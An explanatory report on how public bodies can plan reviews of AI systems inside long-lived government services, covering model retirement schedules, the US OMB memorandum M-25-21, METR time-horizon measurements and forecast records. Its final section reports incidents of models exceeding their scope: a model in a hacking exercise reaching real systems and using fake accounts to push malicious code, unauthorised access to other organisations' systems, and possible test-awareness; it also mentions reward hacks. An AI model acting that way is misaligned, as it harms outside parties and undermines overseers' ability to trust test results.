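# Planning reviews of long-lived public systems as AI capabilities grow

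## Public systems that outlast the AI inside them

In public administration, review planning means deciding in advance when a public body will re-examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system it has approved, what it will measure, and who may then change or withdraw the approval. Public bodies need to plan these reviews because governments are putting AI into benefits, tax, health care, transport and defence systems that they expect to run for decades, while the AI models inside them go off the market after one to three years. The replacement models differ in capabilities and behaviour.

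A long-lived public system is one that a public body relies on for a decade or more, whether or not its AI part lasts that long. Some last far longer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Information Technology* (2025) gives the ages of the 11 federal systems it ranked as most in need of modernisation. The youngest is about 23 years old. A Defense Department contract management system is 60, two Treasury systems that support tax processing are 59 and 51, and a health department system for clinical and patient records work is 55. Age counted towards the ranking, so these figures show how long a system can last, and the typical lifespan may be much shorter. Replacement is also slow. GAO found that once the Federal Aviation Administration has planned a new air traffic control system, the project can take more than 12 years on average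 to finish.

Public bodies already know how to replace the parts of an old system. The oldest hardware under the 51-year-old Treasury system had been in place for only six months. Replacing a language model (the kind of AI that reads and writes text) is a different sort of job, because a new model can give a different answer to the same file, while a new server runs the same program and should produce the same tax bill.

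The AI models inside these systems are replaced often. Anthropic's retirement list, *Model deprecations*, shows Claude Opus 4.1 lasting twelve months, from August 2025 to August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasting fourteen. OpenAI's list, *Deprecations*, gives the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an unusually long run, to October 2026. Microsoft, which rents out several developers' models through its cloud service, sets each model's retirement date at launch, normally eighteen months ahead.

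### Who can change the model

How much those dates constrain an agency depends on where the model runs. A vendor-hosted model runs on the vendor's computers. The agency sends it text over a network and gets text back, but never holds a copy of the model. An agency-run model runs on computers that the agency owns or rents, and the agency holds a copy of its weights, the numbers that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds.

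| | Vendor-hosted model | Agency-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor fixes them for each version | The agency keeps its copy as it is, or retrains it if the licence allows |
| Replacement | The agency may move early; the vendor sets the last day | The agency decides |
| Instructions and documents given to the model | The agency writes and chooses them | The agency writes and chooses them |
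| Settings and interface | The vendor decides what it offers | The agency decides |
| Security repairs | Mostly the vendor's job | The agency's job |
| Testing | The agency sends questions and studies the answers | The agency can also examine the model directly |

Microsoft keeps the weights of a fully released hosted model fixed. Customers on its standard service can choose to take each new default version when it appears, to switch only when their version is retired, or never to switch. If they choose never to switch, the service stops on the retirement date, which Microsoft will not extend. Microsoft may also retire a model at shorter notice over a security or compliance problem. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, with an exception for safety and compliance, and may sometimes sell a customer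 dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

US public bodies can have less time than these figures suggest. Microsoft runs a separate cloud for them, Azure Government, which has the same retirement dates as its commercial cloud. Commercial cloud customers can try a replacement model about 90 days before the old one retires, but government cloud customers get only about 30 days. When the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft's automatic upgrade replaced it with GPT-5.1 in the commercial cloud and the older GPT-4.1 in the government cloud, so two bodies that had approved the same model could end up with different ones. Switching also gives a body little extra time. Microsoft's separate schedule for the government cloud had GPT-4.1 replacing the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026, just over a year before GPT-4.1 itself retires on 14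 October 2027.

Vendors also change the settings and tools around a model. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting from its newest interface. Developers use this setting to make a model's answers more or less variable. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers built and stored tests of its models, to close on 30 November 2026. Customers who kept tests there had to move them before they could repeat them on the next model.

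An agency that runs its own model does not have to replace it on a vendor's schedule. But it has to find the computers and staff to run the model, and it has to live with the model's weaknesses for as long as it uses it.

### What can change after an approval

An approval is based on evidence the agency gathered at a particular time: test results, a description of the task, and assumptions about who would check the output. Evidence age is the time since the agency gathered it. A review is a formal reassessment of the system's risks and oversight, and it can end in approval, new conditions or withdrawal. An old test result may still be valid, depending on three kinds of change since the test.

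*The model changes* when the vendor updates it or the agency replaces it. A model's capability is what it can do when asked and equipped to do it, while its behaviour is what it does in actual use. A newer model is usually more capable, but its behaviour on a given task can get worse. For example, it might write a clearer summary of a claimant's file but leave out a date that the old model always included. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) warns officials against treating high benchmark scores as proof of reliability, because leading systems excel in difficult fields and still fail at some tasks that look simpler.

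*The use widens.* The model stays the same, but people give it more to do or give its output more weight. For example, a manager might extend a tool from one regional office to the whole country, or staff might start relying on a summary instead of reading the file. This change is easy to miss because it can happen without new software.

*The surroundings change.* Here the model and its official task stay the same, but the law, the applicants, the data or the staff change. Of these surroundings, approvals depend most on human oversight, which means that people have the information, time and authority to check what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. Providing these costs money. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture made the judgement quoted in the title in October 2026. This is one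 official's view, not a measurement of how much checking has stopped. Still, if an approval assumed that a person would check every output, a staffing cut can remove the basis for that approval even if the AI stays the same.

Freezing the model, as an agency can when it runs its own, therefore deals with only one of the three.

Governments face what Xavier, borrowing a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties, and revising the controls as evidence comes in, with no approval treated as final. The argument synthesizes other work, and Xavier did not test the proposed framework in any agency.

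### An existing review regime: US memorandum M-25-21

The US federal government has turned a version of this idea into binding instructions. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a March 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found more continuity than the change of government would suggest. The new memorandum gives less priority to bias and equity and merges two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. It keeps the central rule that an agency must meet a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum as a White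 House official and so has some stake in its legacy, but both texts contain the central rule.

The new category is high-impact AI. OMB defines it as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
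- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding applications for critical benefits, determining whether someone remains eligible, and detecting fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

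How OMB's category applies depends heavily on the words "principal basis". OMB's list includes screening people before they are hired. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI only assists and a person actually judges the applicants. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person does, and this can change over time.

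For high-impact AI, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before use:** test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. **Impact assessment:** write down the purpose, expected benefits, data, risks and costs, and update the account over the AI's life.
3. **Ongoing monitoring:** look for harm, and for changes in the system, its context or its data.
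4. **Training:** teach operators, periodically, to interpret the output and act on it.
5. **Human oversight:** provide oversight and accountability that suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies:** offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. **Feedback:** let users and the public comment, and use what they report.

The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the AI and requirements for reassessing it after a "significant modification", roughly a change big enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development examines the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. OMB lets each agency decide the interval between scheduled reassessments.

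Under a separate provision for hosted models, an agency that cannot see the model, its code or its data must test it from outside, for instance by sending it queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Later guidance also requires vendors to supply documents that describe a model's training, safeguards and benchmark scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents help an agency choose a model, but they cannot replace a test on the agency's own files.

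The regime covers only the AI functions of a system and leaves the rest to other rules. It does not apply to AI inside national security systems, and small pilots can be exempt. A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. How well they have done so is a separate question, but the administration's AI transparency rules still mattered in October 2026, when *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) faulted the Department of Homeland Security for falling short of them.

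### A benefits agency and its fifteen-year system

Suppose a US benefits agency buys a case-management system that it expects to use for fifteen years. Caseworkers keep claimants' files and record decisions in it. The agency adds a vendor-hosted language model to summarise long files, and the vendor's terms resemble Microsoft's for its government cloud.

Suppose the model went on sale in January. The agency tests it in March on closed cases, approves it in June and switches it on in September, when the test results are six months old. The model retires eighteen months after its launch, in July of the following year, which leaves ten months of service. The agency can try the replacement in its own cloud from about June, or in the commercial cloud from about April, using made-up files if its privacy rules keep real ones out. That gives it one month, or three at best, to get from first test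 to first use, which took six months the first time. At eighteen months per model, the agency will go through at least ten models before the case-management system reaches the end of its planned life.

In the third year, the agency also starts using the model to draft decisions on claims, which caseworkers edit and sign. The March tests, and any later ones like them, measured whether summaries were accurate and complete, so they provide no evidence on whether a draft applies the eligibility rules correctly. If the drafts become a principal basis for the decisions, this use also falls under OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, even if a caseworker signs them.

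The summaries may have earlier become a principal basis for deciding whether someone gets paid, even if the vendor changed nothing and no manager approved a new use. At first, caseworkers read the summary and then the file. But if staff leave and the queue grows, many may read only the summary by the second winter.

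## How much capabilities change between two reviews

When the benefits agency's model is retired after eighteen months, its replacement will probably be more capable, and the agency needs some idea of how much more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this change, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. (An agent is a model with tools and with software that lets it work through many steps.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times shorter.

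### From timed experts to a curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure runs as follows:

1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. Where it has no reliable times, it falls back on estimates.
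2. METR gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and then runs the agent six times on every task in a larger test set.
3. Software scores the runs. Staff check suspicious ones for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets the points without doing the work.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
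5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert takes, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a five-hour horizon at 50% would then have a one-hour horizon at 80%. At 99%, which is closer to what a payments office would want, the same curve gives a horizon of about a minute and a half.

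That last number is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit both ends separately. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

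GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that doesn't mean it succeeded half the time on every task of that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore fail every time on one type of task without this being visible in its average success rate.

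### Doubling times and the growth formula

In 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a larger task set and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time in METR's November 2026 update at roughly 3.6 months.

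These figures cover different periods, so they shouldn't be read as successive measurements of the same thing. The January 2026 release alone gives a doubling time of 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Later starting points give shorter doubling times because growth has been faster in recent years. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, METR's older task set gave 165 days, compared with 131 days for the new one.

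A doubling time can be turned into growth between two reviews with one formula:

G = 2^(T/d)

T is the review interval, the planned time between the start of one review and the start of the next. d is the horizon's doubling time, in the same units as T, and G is the factor by which the horizon grows over one interval. If T is one year and d is four months, the horizon doubles three times, so G is 8.

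| Review interval | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | about 100 times |
| 4 years | about 116 times | about 4,100 times | about 10,300 times |

The table shows arithmetic, not a forecast. If the starting horizon is one 40-hour week, the bottom right cell corresponds to tasks that would take a person about 200 working years. Nobody has timed an expert on a task that long, and it is not obvious what succeeding at one would mean.

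The effect of a small error in d also grows with the interval, because d is in the exponent. Changing d from 4 months to 3.6, a difference of only about twelve days, raises G by 12% over six months, 26% over one year and 59% over two years, and makes it two and a half times as large over four years. METR's confidence interval for its 131-day estimate is wider, from 107 to 161 days, which gives growth of between 5 and 11 times in one year, 23 and 113 times in two, and about 540 and 12,800 times in four.

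The formula also assumes that d stays constant, but there is evidence against that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the same speed-up applied to time horizons, d would halve and G would be squared, so growth of 3.3 times a year would become about 11 times. Progress could also slow. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing.

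Past data is not enough to determine how AI capabilities will grow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to METR's results. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

G describes the best models on the market, but the benefits agency would see growth in steps, because a hosted model with fixed weights doesn't become more capable over time. If the agency moved from one leading model to the next after eighteen months, it would get all of that period's growth in one day, a factor of about 6 at a doubling time of seven months, or 32 at 3.6 months. It might also get much less if its vendor moved it to an older model, as Microsoft did with its government cloud customers.

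### How the measuring instrument wears out

A set of tasks is useful for comparing models only while the models still fail some of the tasks. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

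The next model in that line, Claude Opus 4.6, came out only two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for it, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the task set "nearly saturated" and does not take the 12 hours literally. When a model fails only a few tasks, its estimated horizon depends more on the details of the statistics. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

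Measuring a model also takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because of breakdowns, repairs to tasks and checks for reward hacks. METR does not have the staff to evaluate every model, and its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A public body could easily find that nobody has published a time horizon for the model it is about to adopt. If it has a month to test a replacement in the government cloud, it cannot count on an outside evaluator finishing in time.

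METR responded to saturation with a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in their November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Capabilities continued to grow on the long tasks. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week.

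The models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show.

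OpenAI sees similar unevenness in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarizes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026): agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal results with horizons inferred from benchmarks and finds that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the benchmark figure was 26.7 hours and OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

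Naam's ratios are rough. The benchmark horizons were reconstructed from a composite capability score rather than measured directly by METR. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the real-world horizons look too short. Even if the true gap were a tenth of Naam's estimate, a public body that planned around benchmark horizons would expect too much of its model.

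The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain, but METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

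Estimates of growth can be more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between two models stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change that ratio. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

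### Ten times the horizon in a benefits office

If the time horizon on software tasks was four hours for the agency's first model and is forty hours for its replacement, the agency cannot conclude that the new model is ten times as useful or ten times as risky.

Even among software tasks, a tenfold increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

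Horizons in other kinds of work can be far shorter or longer than in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found trends similar to those in software in areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, though the data were noisier. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has not published a horizon for benefits claims, and an agency could not work one out from the software figure.

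METR's tasks are also tidier than office work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. An experienced caseworker knows which employers send misleading payslips and what the last tribunal decision changed, and much of this may not be in the file. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

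A longer time horizon may help with some kinds of work much more than others. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Much of a benefits office's work is similarly made up of short, separate tasks. If a caseworker needs half an hour to summarise a file, the length of the task probably wasn't what limited a model with a four-hour horizon, so a longer horizon may improve the summaries very little. But it could help a great deal with pursuing a disputed claim through weeks of letters.

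If the new model does the old job with fewer mistakes, the risk falls. But the risk may rise if managers see what the model can do and let it draft decisions. The size of the increase would depend on how many claims the model handles, what it is allowed to do without a person, and how quickly someone would notice an error.

### Right once and right every time

For a short task done thousands of times, consistency matters more than the length of the longest task a model can finish. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group repeats the same task with different details, such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the image.

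The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would get a whole group of four questions right, which required answering each question correctly four times out of four, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
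| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try and 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and 29.4 on the second. An agency that compared the two models only on single answers would greatly underestimate how much they differ on a repeated task.

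The errors clustered on particular questions. As a result, the best five models got all sixteen right more often than the roughly 60% of the time expected if each answer had the same independent chance, about 3%, of being wrong. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same group. In most groups where one of the top twelve models made any mistake, it missed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

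Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The benchmark includes reading handwriting and distorted text in pictures, which is close to reading a scanned claim form. On text-only questions, the top nine models got all sixteen answers right in 83% to 97% of groups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the sixteen-answer measure when it could reason at length, but 35.3% at low reasoning effort. An agency that lowered the reasoning effort to save money would need to test the model again.

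An agency should not use these percentages as its own error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while the questions were being written. This makes the benchmark harder for models than ordinary work of the same kind. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly without a calculator or web search.

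The method is easier to carry over than the scores. The benefits agency could run each closed case through the model several times, then change the names or the document order and run it again. A case would pass only if every summary contained the facts the decision depends on. Giving the same cases to a few caseworkers would show whether the model fails more often than they do.

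## Why capability forecasts do not settle how a system will behave

To plan for its next model, the benefits agency has to predict what the models on the market will be able to do when it switches, and how the model it gets will use that ability on claimants' files. Forecasters have a scored record of predicting capabilities, and they have mostly underestimated them. But even the companies that build the models are often unsure how a model will use its capabilities.

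### The record of AI forecasts

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's reckoning, anyone who read a leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

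| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
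| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The 2054 date is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

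Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion suits Todd's earlier view. A different selection gives a different impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August the site had settled five, and in four of those, progress had been slower than predicted. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

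The two records conflict less than they seem to. The largest misses Todd records were about how well models would do on tests. Three of the Ledger's four misses were about workplaces: AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and join the workforce as agents, each by a date that has passed. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People have underrated the models, but the most prominent predictions, at least, overrated how fast AI would change organisations. A forecast of test scores is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work in an organisation such as a benefits office will have changed.

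Cotra's forecast failed sooner than any other in the table. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one more doubling in ten months. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow to about 32 hours by December, and at one every four months it would grow to about 68.

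The measurement was too uncertain to refute the forecast. Growth at the old pace from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, would give about 14 hours in December. Cotra was persuaded instead by Opus 4.6's results on long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

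The March forecast may turn out to be an overcorrection. Faisal reported a November result in which GPT-6 Astra finished about a week's worth of human work. If that means a 40-hour working week, the result is well above the January forecast and well below the March one, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks that long, because people can usually split a month-long project into shorter pieces. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and a forecast in hours would no longer be informative.

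### What a planner can take from the errors

Six forecasts that were all too low are weaker evidence than they look, because they share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own numbers fell about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so several forecasts were too low for the same reason. Todd also misread benchmark scores. Progress from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable next step from 10% is to 20%, not to 12%. Todd corrected both errors at the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. But in January 2026 Cotra made a version of the first error, starting from the slow trend's figure of just under 20 hours and raising it only to 24.

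The forecast errors vary too much for planners to apply a single correction factor. The 80% time horizon milestone came about eight months earlier than forecast, the FrontierMath milestone more than three years earlier, and the Millennium problem milestone 28 years earlier. The forecast for the share of work tasks done with AI help was off by less than two percentage points.

A planner can still use the direction of the forecast errors to choose which mistake to risk. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. A public body that timed a review to that forecast would have scheduled it for 2030, but models were within three points of that score by September 2026. A body that reviews too early loses some staff time finding that little has changed, while one that reviews too late may have spent years using a model very different from the one it tested. Where reviewing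 late would do more harm, it makes sense to treat a forecast date as the late end of the range.

There is a serious argument for the predicted slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent gain, used little computing power at first, so developers could increase it tenfold twice at modest cost. Once it takes up a large share of the computing budget, another tenfold increase requires a total budget several times larger. Buying more chips also has limits, since growth at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. If this argument is right, doubling times should gradually lengthen back towards seven months.

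They had not done so by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI helping with the research, a source of growth that the argument leaves out. A slowdown in 2027 remains possible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to acceleration, and according to Xavier it considers the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. The run of forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026 does not rule out a slowdown either, because forecasters who have just learned to follow the fast trend will overestimate growth if it ends.

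### The same ability, different behaviour

Even with a perfect forecast of an AI system's capabilities, the agency would still have to predict how the system will behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, although it had the same capabilities in the other 34. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

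AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off, so nine in 43 is not a rate for ordinary use. Still, a short test can easily miss such behaviour. If each run had an independent nine-in-43 chance of going wrong, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have seen nothing unusual 31% of the time.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better in tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is improved training. The other is evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognised they were being tested. Improved training should also lead to better behaviour outside tests, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

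A model's behaviour also depends on what it has been told about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An attack that would have been harmless in the simulation therefore reached real computers. Measuring the models' hacking skill could not have predicted this, because the error was in the test environment.

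Smaller differences in set-up change results every day. A model that can search a claimant's earlier files may catch a contradiction that it would miss if it saw only the latest form. Kelly and colleagues found that lowering the reasoning effort can halve a model's score for consistency. An agency that copies a prompt from the vendor's manual may at first get less out of a model than METR does with its tuned set-up. It may later get much more, without a new approval, when somebody improves the prompt or connects another database.

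Models' skills are also uneven. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, yet it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. A benefits office depends on nuanced instructions ("disregard the second payslip if the employer has corrected it"), so those misreadings may matter more to it than the solved tasks. Some high scores may also partly reflect memorized solutions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection from which METR drew its original benchmark, have public solutions that models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks ended up in the benchmark. An agency's closed cases are a better test because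 they are confidential, so a model is unlikely to have seen them.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) treats what agents can do separately from whether they would attempt harmful actions. It rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for how deceptive it was.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers use alignment training to make models behave as intended. Evidence on whether its effects carry over reliably from the training examples to other settings is mixed, and most of it comes from Anthropic. If the effects did carry over reliably to every other setting, an agency could rely on a vendor's tests for much of its own assessment.

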